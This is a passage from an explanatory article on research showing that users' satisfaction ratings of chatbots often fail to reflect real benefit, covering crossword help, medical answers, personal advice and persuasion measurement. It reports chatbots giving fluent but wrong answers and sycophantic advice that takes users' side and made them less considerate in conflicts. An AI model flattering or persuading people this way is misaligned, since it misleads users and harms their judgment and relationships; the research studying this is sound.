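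An earlier trial had similar results. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations didn't make it more appealing or affect people's social and emotional health, although people became more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

### When satisfied users are no better off

In the crossword task, Lee and colleagues asked players how helpful the model had been "independent of its fluency". Players rated TextDavinci the most helpful on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one. On another, they did worse with both TextDavinci and TextBabbage. Overall, players rated TextBabbage more helpful than Davinci (2.27 against 1.92 out of 5), although they filled in fewer letters correctly with it (47% against 55%). The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but there's no sign that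 TextBabbage helped more.

The researchers suspect that players believed wrong answers because the models wrote them clearly and confidently. TextBabbage, for example, told one player that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup. People may therefore be unable to ignore fluency even when asked to. Players' ratings are still useful for other purposes, such as measuring enjoyment, since many people do crosswords for fun. Players enjoyed working with TextDavinci the most.

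People find it especially hard to rate advice on subjects they don't know well. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers to patients' questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople gave all three models similarly good ratings. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were often harder for laypeople to understand. The groups were very small, but this conflict matters because patients need answers that are both correct and understandable.

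People who follow personal advice may not know for a long time whether it was good. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships, but that their well-being was no better for it. They also cite two 2026 studies of sycophantic advice. Cheng and colleagues found that it made people less inclined to behave considerately in conflicts, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that, over time, it made talking to people feel less satisfying. A user who has fallen out with a sister might well give five stars to a chatbot that takes their side, but the rating wouldn't show whether the siblings are speaking again.

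When a question has a known right answer, researchers can directly measure whether a model's writing helps people or only persuades them. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people with medical training answered an exam question, read a model's analysis, and explained their reasons if they changed their answer. An evaluator can then count how many people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and how many switched from right to wrong. If a more polished version of the same analysis increases both numbers equally, the polish has made the analysis more persuasive but not more useful.
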